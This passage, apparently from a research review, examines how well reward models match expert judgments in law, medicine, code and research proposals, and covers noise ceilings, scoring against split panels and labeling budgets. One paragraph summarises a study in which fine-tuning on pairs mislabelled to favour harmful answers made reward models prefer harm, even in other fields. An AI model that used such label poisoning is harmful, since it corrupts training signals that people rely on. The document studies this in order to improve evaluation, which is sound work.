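The last column compares the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. The scalar model came closest to Opus 4.7 on analysis and decision tasks, where the preferred answers were much longer. It fell furthest behind on knowledge tasks, where the lengths were almost equal. A bias toward long answers would produce this pattern, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

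Annotators agreed with one another on only 79% of the pairs they rechecked. Opus 4.7 could score higher because two inconsistent annotators can disagree with each other more often than a more consistent judge disagrees with the final label.

Nearly half of the decision pairs (137 of 296) ask for a prediction of a prison sentence. A formula deducted one mark from each of these answers for every month it differed from the reference sentence. A careful lawyer could therefore prefer the better-reasoned answer and still be marked wrong because the other happened to be closer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 93.0% on knowledge but 73.0% on decisions.

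### General preference training and legal accuracy

Huang and colleagues conclude that training on general preferences transfers poorly to law, since prompted language models took the top places. But those were mostly very large models, and the specialised reward models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Their own results allow a fairer comparison, between a language model that someone simply prompts and a reward model built from that same language model:

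| Base language model | Prompted as a judge | Trained as a Skywork-Reward-V2 reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.4% | 70.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.2% | 71.4% |

Preference training helped in all three cases, especially with the weakest base model. At the larger size, it did not make up for a weaker base model, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama versions ended about seven points apart after training on the same preference data. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in what the base models already knew about Chinese law or how well they read Chinese.

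Training on legal data did not reliably produce better reward models. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score answers to legal questions with access to the reference answers, which produced about 39,000 training pairs. A scalar reward model built from Qwen3-8B and trained on these pairs scored 73.0%, below the 75.7% that Qwen3-8B scored with a prompt alone. A version that writes out its judgment scored 79.0%. With the older Qwen2.5-7B as the base, the scalar model beat prompting by about seven points. The legal training set was far smaller than Skywork's 26 million pairs, so these results don't show that legal labels are worth less than general ones.

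### Reference answers and rubrics

Showing the judge a reference answer raised Opus 4.7 from 86.9% to 91.8% and GPT-5.2 from 80.5% to 88.7%. Huang and colleagues recommend using reference answers wherever they exist. This is sensible, but part of the gain comes from how they made the labels. The rubrics were based on the reference answers, and the prompt for Gemini's marking could include them too, so a judge that sees one has information that went into the label. Opus 4.7 rose to 96.1% on decision tasks, where a judge that sees the reference sentence can find the closer of two predictions by subtraction.

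The benefit was less reliable for writing, where many different documents can be good. Opus 4.7 gained about three points there and GPT-5.2 gained six, but GPT-4o lost three and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 lost five.

The team also asked five language models to write their own rubric before judging. Four models' scores changed by about one point or less, while Kimi K2.5's fell from 80.7% to 71.8%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models' rubrics were too generic, with criteria such as clarity and completeness that would not catch a missing surcharge rate. The experiment did not test rubrics written by people with legal training. *LexReward* (2026) uses rubrics for training. It converts rubric scores into preference pairs, trains a separate Chinese legal reward model on each of three aspects of an answer, and merges the three models into one.

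### Victorian criminal law

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) present a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, with 1,220 pairs on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia. They wanted reward models to favour answers that stick to the legal passages supplied with a question, or a refusal when those passages do not contain the answer.

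Experts wrote the 100 underlying questions, but no lawyer judged the pairs. Four language models answered each question with and without the passage that supports the right answer, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B labelled them, with expert-written answers to consult. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with an AI judge. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt the pairs using three other language models as labellers, 91.7% kept the same preferred answer, but the team acknowledges that agreement among models does not replace validation by legal experts.

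Before training, the language model Ministral-8B rated the preferred answer as more probable 59.3% of the time. Training on the Victorian pairs raised the figure only to 61.9%, while training on general pairs about sticking to supplied documents raised it to 67.6%. In the legal pairs, refusals were short and answers were long, and this difference interfered with what the model was meant to learn. After the team rewrote some answers to even out the lengths, training on both kinds of pair raised the figure to 84.9%.

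The team also tested the trained model on questions about American law with known answers. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The untrained model had almost always answered "yes" and got only 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "no" right. On bar exam questions, accuracy rose from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain within the margin of error.

### Medical images

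*Med-RewardBench* had three general practitioners judge pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. It took the questions from public datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models could answer. Twelve other models wrote answers, and the benchmark paired two at random for each question. Many pairs are therefore close in quality, and the Chinese legal benchmark would have excluded them.

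OpenAI's o1 scored highest of the 32 models, at 68.9%. The best open model, Qwen2-VL-72B, scored 65.3%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%, not far above guessing. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

The reference standard also has limits. The doctors compared answers on creativity and responsiveness as well as accuracy, so a model could lose points without making a medical mistake. Some of the images are tissue slides and scans, which a hospital would ask pathologists and radiologists to interpret. A general practitioner knows far more about these images than a crowd worker does, but is not a specialist in interpreting them.

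The team also trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-7B, in two ways without doctors' labels. Training it to imitate a larger model's answers raised its score from 52.2% to 57.5%. Training it to prefer the larger model's answers to a smaller model's raised it to 54.9%.

### Medical reasoning, step by step

A correct diagnosis can rest on a test result that the model made up. Process reward models address this by scoring each step of the reasoning. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 6,500 medical questions. Language models inserted errors into sound reasoning, for example by removing a safety check or inventing a finding, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals then reviewed the labels. On a sample that two physicians labelled independently, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps.

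The main measure, PRMScore, averages the F1 scores for detecting wrong steps and recognising right ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of real cases that a model finds and the share of its findings that are correct. PRMScore is not comparable with the pairwise accuracies above.

| Model | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 57.5 | 60.4% |
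| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, an earlier medical process reward model | 56.1 | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on 6,870 further questions from the same project | 86.6 | 75.7% |

The earlier medical model caught the most errors in this table but also often raised false alarms. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of wrong steps but accepted only 15.9% of right ones. An auditor who looked only at errors caught would rank both models above GPT-5.4.

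The trained model had an advantage because the same procedure produced the errors in its training data and in the test. Even so, it missed nearly half of the places where a necessary earlier step was absent and about a third of the errors involving safety checks. It caught 97.5% of wrong quantities, which are visible in the text, unlike an omitted question about allergies.

Zheng and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. The model's detection rate for missing safety checks was 20 points higher when its training data included examples of them than when the same amount of data left them out. Its overall score, PRMScore, was only 0.57 higher. A reward model trained on labels from raters who never notice missing safety checks could therefore miss them too, with little effect on its overall score.

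Skill at checking mathematics did not carry over well. The best process reward model trained on mathematics caught 31.7% of the wrong medical steps.

### Code

For code, auditors can check whether a program works by running it instead of asking an expert panel. They still need professional reviewers to judge qualities that tests do not cover, such as whether another programmer will understand the code. The raters who label the training data are often programmers already, as they were for HelpSteer3-Preference and CriticGPT, so auditors have to determine which specialist knowledge those raters lack.

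In the study by Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, developers usually saw no difference between the secure and the vulnerable program, but when they did choose one, they were right about 87% of the time. A reward model trained on enough of these labels could therefore learn to favour the secure program, if the developers guessed at random on the other pairs rather than following a habit such as picking the shorter program.

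None of the code studies discussed so far tests this prediction by scoring a reward model trained on non-expert labels against professional reviewers of the same programs. The users and programmers in *BigCodeArena* agreed closely, which suggests that such an audit would find few problems with the reward model on everyday programs and should focus on specialised ones.

### Research proposals

Nobody can run a test to find out whether a research idea is good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models predict the preferences of AI safety researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals, written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

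The benchmark has 92 pairs of these proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. No other model did clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%.

With 92 pairs, random guessing would 95% of the time score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score is at the edge of what chance could plausibly explain, and a score slightly below 50% does not show that a model judges worse than chance. The real range is wider because the pairs reuse 50 proposals and so are not independent.

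Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. The models were given the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. Removing the question improved the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. When the models were given examples of earlier preferences, they often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

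A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering. More time might raise both figures, but it might also change which proposals the researchers preferred. In that case, the current labels reflect quick impressions.

### How filtering raises the scores

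Before any filtering or discussion, the researchers in *TASTE* agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 49% over all judgments and 68% among those that researchers still held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues also required the scores to differ by at least two points. For proposals that answered different questions, this raised agreement from 64% to 79% and cut the number of pairs from 914 to 147. The 77% estimate for humans and Fable 5's 60% both apply to the pairs that passed these filters.

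Discarding close pairs has the same effect on a reward model's score. Suppose that 60% of the pairs a reward model meets in use have a clear winner and 40% are close. If it is right on 87% of the clear pairs and 60% of the close ones, its overall accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.87 + 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0.762$$

or about 76%. A benchmark made only of clear pairs would report 87%.

Huang and colleagues also filtered the Chinese legal benchmark in a way that matters more for an audit. They dropped every pair on which the human checker rejected the automatic preference, which removes the cases an expert audit is meant to find, where a person with legal training overruled an AI model. In their recheck, annotators agreed with the automatic preference about 80% of the time, or 86% excluding ties. If the 80% held for all candidate pairs, a reward model that always made the same choice as the automatic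 scorer would agree with the law students on 80% of the candidates but on 100% of the pairs left after filtering.

*MedPRMBench* has a milder version of this problem. Zheng and colleagues accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They excluded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidates because their corrections failed that vote. Some of those corrections were surely mistakes, but others may have reflected knowledge that the models lacked.

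Other selection rules can raise or lower scores. Franzone and colleagues compared 3,600 pairs of answers and discarded about two thirds as ties, which makes their test easier. *Med-RewardBench* excludes questions that most small models could answer, which makes it harder. Its 68.9% score could have been higher than the 86.9% for Chinese law if the teams had swapped methods.

A filtered benchmark can still rank reward models correctly. Huang and colleagues had ten reward models pick the best of four answers that a small language model gave to questions from two other legal tests. Ranked by the results, the models came out in almost the same order as on the benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.98). But the check used only 50 questions from each test, and one of the tests had also supplied 182 of the benchmark's pairs. Picking with Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average score only from 51.0 to 54.3,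 and the best scalar reward model raised it only to 52.4.

### What the results reveal about training labels

To isolate the effect of non-expert labels, a researcher would train two copies of a reward model on the same pairs, one with lay labels and one with expert labels, and score both against a separate expert panel. None of these studies did that. *MedPRMBench* comes closest. Zheng and colleagues trained their model with and without the physicians' review of the training data, three times each:

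| Training data | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught | Sound chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With physician review | 86.5 | 76.7% | 2.1% |
| Without physician review | 84.8 | 70.1% | 5.6% |

The physicians' review improved the overall score by less than two points but cut false alarms on sound reasoning by more than half. The labels it corrected came from an automated process that had planted the errors, so their rough locations were already known. Lay raters would have had to find the errors themselves, so the benefit of physicians over lay raters could be much larger. However, the test labels went through the same kind of review, so some of the gain may come from the model learning the reviewers' conventions.

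*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tests the effect of labels in an extreme case by fine-tuning models on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was labeled as better. A reward model trained on medical pairs labeled this way preferred the harmful answer in 99% of new medical pairs, 97% of legal pairs and 55% of pairs on relationship advice, though its training pairs included no legal examples. Bad labels in one field can therefore make a reward model's judgments worse in another. But lay raters mislabel only some pairs, and they seldom choose an answer because it is harmful, so the experiment doesn't show how far their mistakes would spread.

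## How high can a reward model score when the experts disagree?

Experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, so even a reward model that always favoured the better answer would not match every expert judgment. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could be expected to get against a given reference standard. Without it, an auditor cannot tell whether a score of 77% is mediocre or close to the best possible.

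For research proposals, Baig and colleagues estimated that one researcher would match another's preference 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the best model. Under simple assumptions, a model could score as high as about 87%, higher than the 77% agreement between researchers.

### Calculating the ceiling

Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that two experts each choose it with probability *a*, independently of one another. Their rate of agreement *A* is then

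$$A = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

if the experts are right more often than not. Agreement of 77% implies that *a* is about 0.87. A perfect reward model matches an expert whenever the expert is right, which is 87% of the time. The majority of three such experts is right about 95% of the time, and larger majorities do better still:

| Reference standard | Perfect reward model | Reward model as accurate as one expert |
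|---|---|---|
| One expert | 87% | 77% |
| Majority of three | 95% | 83% |
| Majority of five | 98% | 85% |

A reward model that agrees with one expert 77% of the time is therefore about as accurate as another expert, and can still improve. By the same arithmetic, a model that agrees with one expert 60% of the time picks the better answer 64% of the time.

Many researchers report agreement between human annotators as the upper limit on a model's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in medical journals, university lectures and slides by a well-known textbook's authors. They tested it by simulating two annotators who applied the same rule with random errors, then training a simple model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the annotators' labels matched each other with an F1 of 0.58,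 while the model's matched theirs with an F1 of 0.67. The model did better because it always gave the more probable label, whereas each annotator sometimes gave the less probable one. In further simulations, the model could score lower than the annotators' agreement when they used information it lacked.

### Uneven difficulty

The calculation assumes that experts are equally accurate on every pair. Suppose instead that they are always right on 54% of pairs and guess on the other 46%. They still agree 77% of the time (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.5), but now a perfect reward model would match one of them only 77% of the time. Adding experts would not raise that figure, because their majority vote on the guessed pairs would still be random.

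If experts err independently and never do worse than guessing, the highest score a reward model can reach against one expert is between 77% and 87%, the ceilings in these two cases. Two or three votes per pair are too few to tell where in that range it falls, but five can give some idea.

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) collected five votes per pair for a graphic-design dataset that is also called *TASTE*. Professional designers compared AI-generated images on nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony. From the published vote splits, any two designers on a panel agreed about 58% of the time. Both versions of the model can reproduce that figure, but they predict different splits:

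| Vote | Observed | Predicted if all pairs are equally hard | Predicted if designers either know or guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 16% | 21% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 39% | 27% |
| 3 to 2 | 47% | 45% | 53% |

The votes better fit the assumption that all the image pairs are equally hard to judge. Under that assumption, each designer picks the better image about 70% of the time, and a perfect model would agree with the majority of five designers 83% of the time.

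### Shared mistakes

Experts also share mistakes, for example because they learned the same outdated rule. Suppose that this rule leads every expert to the wrong answer on 10% of pairs, and that each is independently right 85% of the time on the rest. Two experts still agree 77% of the time, but an audit would now favour a reward model that had learned the outdated rule over one that was always right:

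| Reward model | Match with one expert | Match with majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 76.5% | 84.5% |
| Follows the outdated rule, otherwise right | 86.5% | 94.5% |

More experts with the same training would not close the gap.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves limits on annotators' accuracy that hold even if their mistakes are not independent. If one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right, then equally accurate annotators who agree 77% of the time can be right at most 88% of the time (√0.77). This is an upper limit, and the experts in the example above are right 76.5% of the time.

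Xu and colleagues also prove that a model's true accuracy is at least its score against the combined labels, provided that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the mistake. The reward model with the outdated rule breaks this condition, so it can score 94.5% against the majority while being right on only 90% of pairs. An auditor cannot check the condition from the panel's votes and needs outside evidence, such as a current guideline or a patient's later outcome.

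### What physicians disagree about in HealthBench

The largest set of evidence on expert disagreement about chatbot answers comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. It includes criteria for good answers, written by physicians, and physicians' judgments of whether particular answers met them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

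That leaves agreement of 77.5%, barely above the 77% that a model would reach by marking every criterion as "met", since 77% of the physicians' marks were "met". Researchers therefore often use macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met" and so penalises a model that ignores the rarer mark.

By this measure, models can already predict a physician's marks better than another physician can. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.698 for Google's Gemma-4-31B on the HealthBench judgments, compared with 0.672 for physicians scored against colleagues who had marked the same case. This does not mean Gemma is the better doctor, because a model that marks consistently can beat a physician on this test, just as the simple model beat the simulated annotators.

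Borgohain and Mariathas also divided up the variance in the marks. Differences between physicians, such as in leniency, accounted for 2.4%. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%, which varied from case to case.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers, as when one answer tells a patient to call an ambulance, another does not, and both physicians mark them accordingly. The published figures allow a rough separation of the two. Two physicians marking the same case differ 22% of the time, which corresponds to a variance of 0.11 (half that rate) out of a total of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up about 61% of the total variance, including the 2.4% from individual physicians. About 23% of the total comes from differences between cases that the physicians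 agree on.

The 2.4% means that an auditor could not reduce disagreement much by removing a few harsh or lenient physicians. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, the disagreement rate changed by 0.06 percentage points. Choosing different criteria would not help much either. Although the criterion explains 15.8% of the variance in the marks, it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagree.

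Missing information mattered more. A separate group judgment by physicians had sorted some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording was associated with 2.55 times the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical ambiguity had no detectable association. If the missing information caused the whole difference, supplying it would raise the ceiling against one physician from about 83% to 93% under the simple formula. But these are correlations, and conversations that lack information may differ in other ways, such as which criteria apply to them. The categories also explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Real patients leave out details,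 and an audit that supplied them all could not test whether a reward model favours answers that ask for them.

Most of the disagreement remains unexplained. Individual physicians may be inconsistent, which could account for some of it, but the data can't be used to check this because no physician marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice. Pathologists who diagnosed atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) on the first reading did so again only 53% of the time.

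### Five ways to score against a split panel

An auditor has to decide what counts as a correct choice when the experts split, and the decision can reverse the ranking of two reward models. For example, three experts might judge ten pairs, all agreeing on five and splitting two to one on the other five.

- Reward model X sides with the experts on all five unanimous pairs but with the majority on only two of the split pairs.
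- Reward model Y gets one unanimous pair wrong but sides with the majority on four of the split pairs.

Suppose also that X predicts that 90% of experts will share its choice on the unanimous pairs and 60% on the split pairs, while Y predicts 90% on both kinds.

| Scoring method | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the majority | 70% | 80% |
| Match with the majority, split pairs dropped | 100% | 80% |
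| Average error in the predicted share of votes | 14 points | 28 points |
| Match with two experts who agree, leaving out the third (an expert scores 75%) | 85% | 80% |
| Does at least as well as an expert (alternative annotator test) | 100% | 90% |

Y wins by majority vote and loses by every other method.

Majority vote treats a two-to-one split as being as certain as a unanimous vote. If each expert is right 87% of the time and errs independently, three experts who all agree are right more than 99% of the time, but the majority in a two-to-one split is right only 87% of the time. In a medical audit, Y's one error on a pair where every doctor agreed could matter more than the three times X sided with the minority.

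**Dropping split pairs** avoids this problem and raises the ceiling to 99.6%, but it also discards about 35% of the pairs in the same example. In practice, these are likely to include the hardest ones. An auditor can keep all the pairs by reporting results for unanimous and split pairs separately.

**Predicting the share of votes** suits a Bradley-Terry reward model, which already converts a difference in scores into a predicted split. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses vote shares for training too, from four preference datasets with several annotators per pair. This method rewards a model for predicting a close vote. But if the minority voters made a mistake, it also rewards the model for predicting how often experts err. And three votes can only produce shares of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the target is imprecise.

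### Leaving one expert out

The fourth method compares the reward model with an expert on equal terms. The auditor removes one expert from the panel, scores both that expert and the reward model against the others, and repeats this for each expert. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a medical version with three chief physicians. The reference was the shared judgment of the two remaining physicians, or a fourth physician's decision if those two disagreed.

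An expert must be scored against a reference that leaves out their own labels, because otherwise they are partly being compared with themselves. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted HealthBench conversations for Japan and had two physicians mark each answer. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of comparable items. The final reference kept their marks where they agreed, and other team members settled the disagreements. Against that reference, the two physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898 on a balanced F1 measure.

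Those scores are weak evidence that each physician is right almost 90% of the time, because two careless physicians who agreed equally often would have the same average. On a yes-or-no question, the final answer matches both physicians when they agree and one of them when they disagree. These two agreed about 75.6% of the time, so their average match with the reference is about 75.6% plus half of the remaining 24.4%, or 87.8%, which is the average of the two published scores.

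Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues made a related mistake. They give 74.1% as the accuracy of one designer against the other four and call it the "natural upper bound" for a model. But their formula divides the larger number of votes by five, so it counts the designer's own vote. In a three-to-two split, leaving out a designer from the majority leaves the other four tied. If ties count as half, a designer's accuracy against the other four is about 60%. Their small model, trained on the designers' choices, reached 61.1%. The 60% and 61.1% figures use slightly different references, but the apparent 13-point gap between the model and a designer largely disappears.

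Some researchers report a range for the highest achievable score. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) calculates the upper bound on the noise ceiling from an average that includes the person being predicted, and the lower bound from an average that excludes them. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes a typical rater's score from the higher score that a model without rater noise could reach. By contrast, *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) derives "upper bounds" from how well single raters match the combined ratings, but notes that models may exceed these estimates.

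Scores above an estimated ceiling should be checked. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates the ceiling from one half of the annotators and scores the model on the other half, so that the same random errors do not affect both. It treats a score clearly above the ceiling as a warning that the estimate may be too low or that the model may have seen the test labels. In an expert audit, another possible explanation is that the reward model shares the experts' mistakes.

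### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the leave-one-out comparison into a statistical test of whether a model could replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. On each item, count how many of the remaining experts share the model's judgment and how many share the excluded expert's.
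3. Find the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the expert, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the expert's share minus an allowance, *ε*.
5. Repeat for every expert, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance, *ε*, reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, so a model can pass even if it does somewhat worse than the experts. That is reasonable for someone who wants cheap labels, but an auditor who wants to know whether a reward model is as good as an expert should set *ε* close to zero.

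In their experiments with six models from 2024 and earlier, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompting. The dataset most like reward modelling was MT-Bench, where experts compare two chatbots' conversations. None of the six models passed it with simple prompting, although GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time and pairs of experts agreed only 66% of the time. High disagreement among experts makes the test harder to pass because it is harder to tell whether the model or an expert agrees better with the other experts.

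Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always predicts the majority vote does at least as well as every expert on every item. With only three experts and two possible answers, however, a model can also score 100% while siding with the minority, as X does on three pairs in the ten-pair example. If the test leaves out an expert from the majority, the other two disagree, so either answer matches one of them. If it leaves out the dissenter, the model cannot do worse, because the dissenter matches neither of the others. The model therefore never loses on a split pair, and the percentage depends only on the unanimous pairs. The full test also rewards a model for beating the dissenters, but an auditor who reports only the percentage should use a larger panel.

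### Mistakes or different values?

None of these methods shows why experts disagree. Averaging removes the error if some experts made mistakes, but if they hold different values or follow different professional standards, it treats the more common view as correct.

The designers' votes fit two explanations equally well, so votes alone can't show which is true. Each designer may recognise the better image 70% of the time, in which case a perfect model would score at most 83%. Or neither image may be better and 70% of designers simply prefer one of them, so there is no right answer.

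Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues tried to rule out groups of designers with opposing tastes by looking for cycles, in which the majority prefers image A to B, B to C, and C to A. They expected opposing groups to produce more cycles than random voting would, but no criterion had more. However, if three designers share one ranking and two share the opposite ranking, the three win every vote and no cycle appears. The result is therefore weak evidence against a simple split into two groups.

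Medicine offers clearer examples of differing values. Besides the 59% agreement on which values were at stake, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* reports what 25 physicians would recommend in the same 50 cases, such as one about whether to hold a psychiatric patient against their will. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The researchers had chosen cases in which both options were medically reasonable, so the figure does not describe everyday medicine.

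The physicians' choices also followed patterns that random errors would be unlikely to produce. For 11 of the 25, a statistical test rejected equal weighting of the patient's wishes, the patient's benefit, avoiding harm and fairness. As a group, the physicians gave the patient's wishes 44% of the total weight, while four of the twelve language models tested gave them only 6% to 13%. An auditor who reduced each case to a majority vote could record such a model's errors without noticing that it consistently undervalued the patient's wishes.

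This seems to conflict with HealthBench, where genuine medical ambiguity did not increase disagreement, but the two studies measured agreement on different questions. Physicians who would choose different treatments can still agree that an answer meets a written criterion, such as explaining that the evidence is uncertain.

The way an auditor asks the question can also create disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of variation in ratings: real differences in interpretation, lapses of attention, and being forced to choose one option when several seem reasonable. Suppose five doctors find two answers equally acceptable, but the form requires them to choose one, and four pick the shorter answer. An audit that scores against the majority vote would then count a reward model as wrong for preferring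 the longer answer, even though no doctor objected to it.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every option they consider reasonable. The usual method requires raters to pick one option and treats a single label as correct. In their experiment on toxic comments, the judge model chosen this way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several correct ratings.

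An auditor can also show experts some of the pairs again a few weeks later. Dissenters who change their minds were probably guessing or careless, so their votes should be averaged. Those who repeat their choice may hold a different value or may be making the same mistake twice, so the auditor has to ask for their reasons. The reference standard should correct errors, such as a doctor citing a withdrawn guideline, but record both views when the disagreement is about values, such as when a doctor puts a patient's independence ahead of a small gain in safety.

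## How should a small budget of expert labels be spent?

For most audits, a small budget is best spent on one careful expert judgment for each of several hundred pairs, sampled evenly across easy and hard cases. More sophisticated sampling and statistics can reduce the number of labels needed, but seldom by more than half, and some methods make a result look more certain than it is. An auditor who only wants to know which of two reward models is better can save the most labels.

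### What an expert judgment costs

Advertised pay for professionals who label AI output varies widely. Mercor claims an average of $86 an hour across all fields (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*). Its *Expert Model Trainer* listing, aimed at doctors, lawyers and other professionals, offers $50 to $140. On 4 December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put rates for law, medicine and finance between $24 at the lowest-paying platform and $300 at the highest-paying. Some specialists can earn more, including civil rights attorneys at up to $400 an hour (EconoTimes, *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*) and oncologists at up to $500 (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026, *Metric Match*).

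Take a budget of $12,000. If doctors earn $150 an hour and spend 12 minutes on each pair, the pace of the professional annotators in *Cheems*, the money buys 80 hours and 400 judgments at $30 each. Other assumptions give very different totals:

| Hourly pay | Minutes per judgment | Cost per judgment | Judgments for $12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $86 | 12 | $17.20 | 697 |
| $150 | 5 | $12.50 | 960 |
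| $150 | 12 | $30.00 | 400 |
| $150 | 25 | $62.50 | 192 |
| $500 | 12 | $100.00 | 120 |

Unell and colleagues assume five minutes for a medical item, and the law students spent roughly 25 minutes on each pair kept for the Chinese legal benchmark. Rushing the experts is a poor way to save money, since the reviewers of ChatGPT's code missed bugs mainly because their reviews were short.

The new non-expert labels an audit needs are cheap compared with expert labels. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 per pair, and at that rate three non-expert labels for each of 400 pairs would cost £720.

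### How many labels are enough?

If experts judge *n* randomly chosen pairs and the reward model matches them on a share *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 pairs and a match rate of 75%, the margin of error is ±4.2 percentage points. Halving it to ±2.1 points takes four times as many labels, or 1,600 pairs, which cost $48,000.

Results for a single topic are much less precise than results for the whole sample. If 40 of the 400 pairs concern drug interactions, the margin of error for those pairs is about 13 points. An auditor who cares about drug interactions should set aside labels for them before sampling.

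### Comparing two reward models

A developer often wants to know whether a new reward model is better than the old one. Suppose the true accuracies are 75% and 80%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. Testing each model on its own random sample would take about 1,090 pairs per model, or 2,180 in total.

Testing both on the same pairs takes far fewer, because any pair that both models get right or both get wrong has no effect on the gap. If *d* is the share of pairs on which only one model is right and *g* is the gap, the number of pairs needed is approximately

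$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - g^2}{g^2}$$

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. With *d* at 20% and *g* at 5 points, *n* is about 620.

To measure the difference in accuracy between two reward models, a developer needs expert labels only for the pairs where the models prefer different answers. When they prefer the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the expert decides. If the models disagree on about 124 of 620 pairs, labeling those at $30 each costs about $3,720, instead of $18,600 for all 620. These labels don't show how accurate either model is on its own.

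Expert mistakes increase the number of pairs and labels needed. By the earlier estimate, researchers who agree with each other 77% of the time are each right 87% of the time. At that accuracy, a true gap of 5 points appears as 3.7 points, and detecting it takes about 1,140 pairs and 228 expert labels.

### Stratified sampling

A simple random sample can by chance contain too many easy pairs. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the pairs into groups and sampling from each. An auditor can form the groups using the reward model's own scores:

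1. Score both answers in every available pair and calculate the difference.
2. Sort the pairs by the size of the difference and divide them into, say, ten equal groups.
3. Draw the same share of pairs at random from each group for the experts to judge.
4. Calculate the reward model's accuracy in each group.
5. Average these accuracies, weighting each group by its size.

Stratification helps if accuracy differs between groups, as it should when a large score difference means that one answer is clearly better. Here is an example with three equal groups and 400 labels:

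| Score difference | Reward model's accuracy | Labels, equal shares | Labels, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 95% | 133 | 78 |
| Medium | 80% | 133 | 143 |
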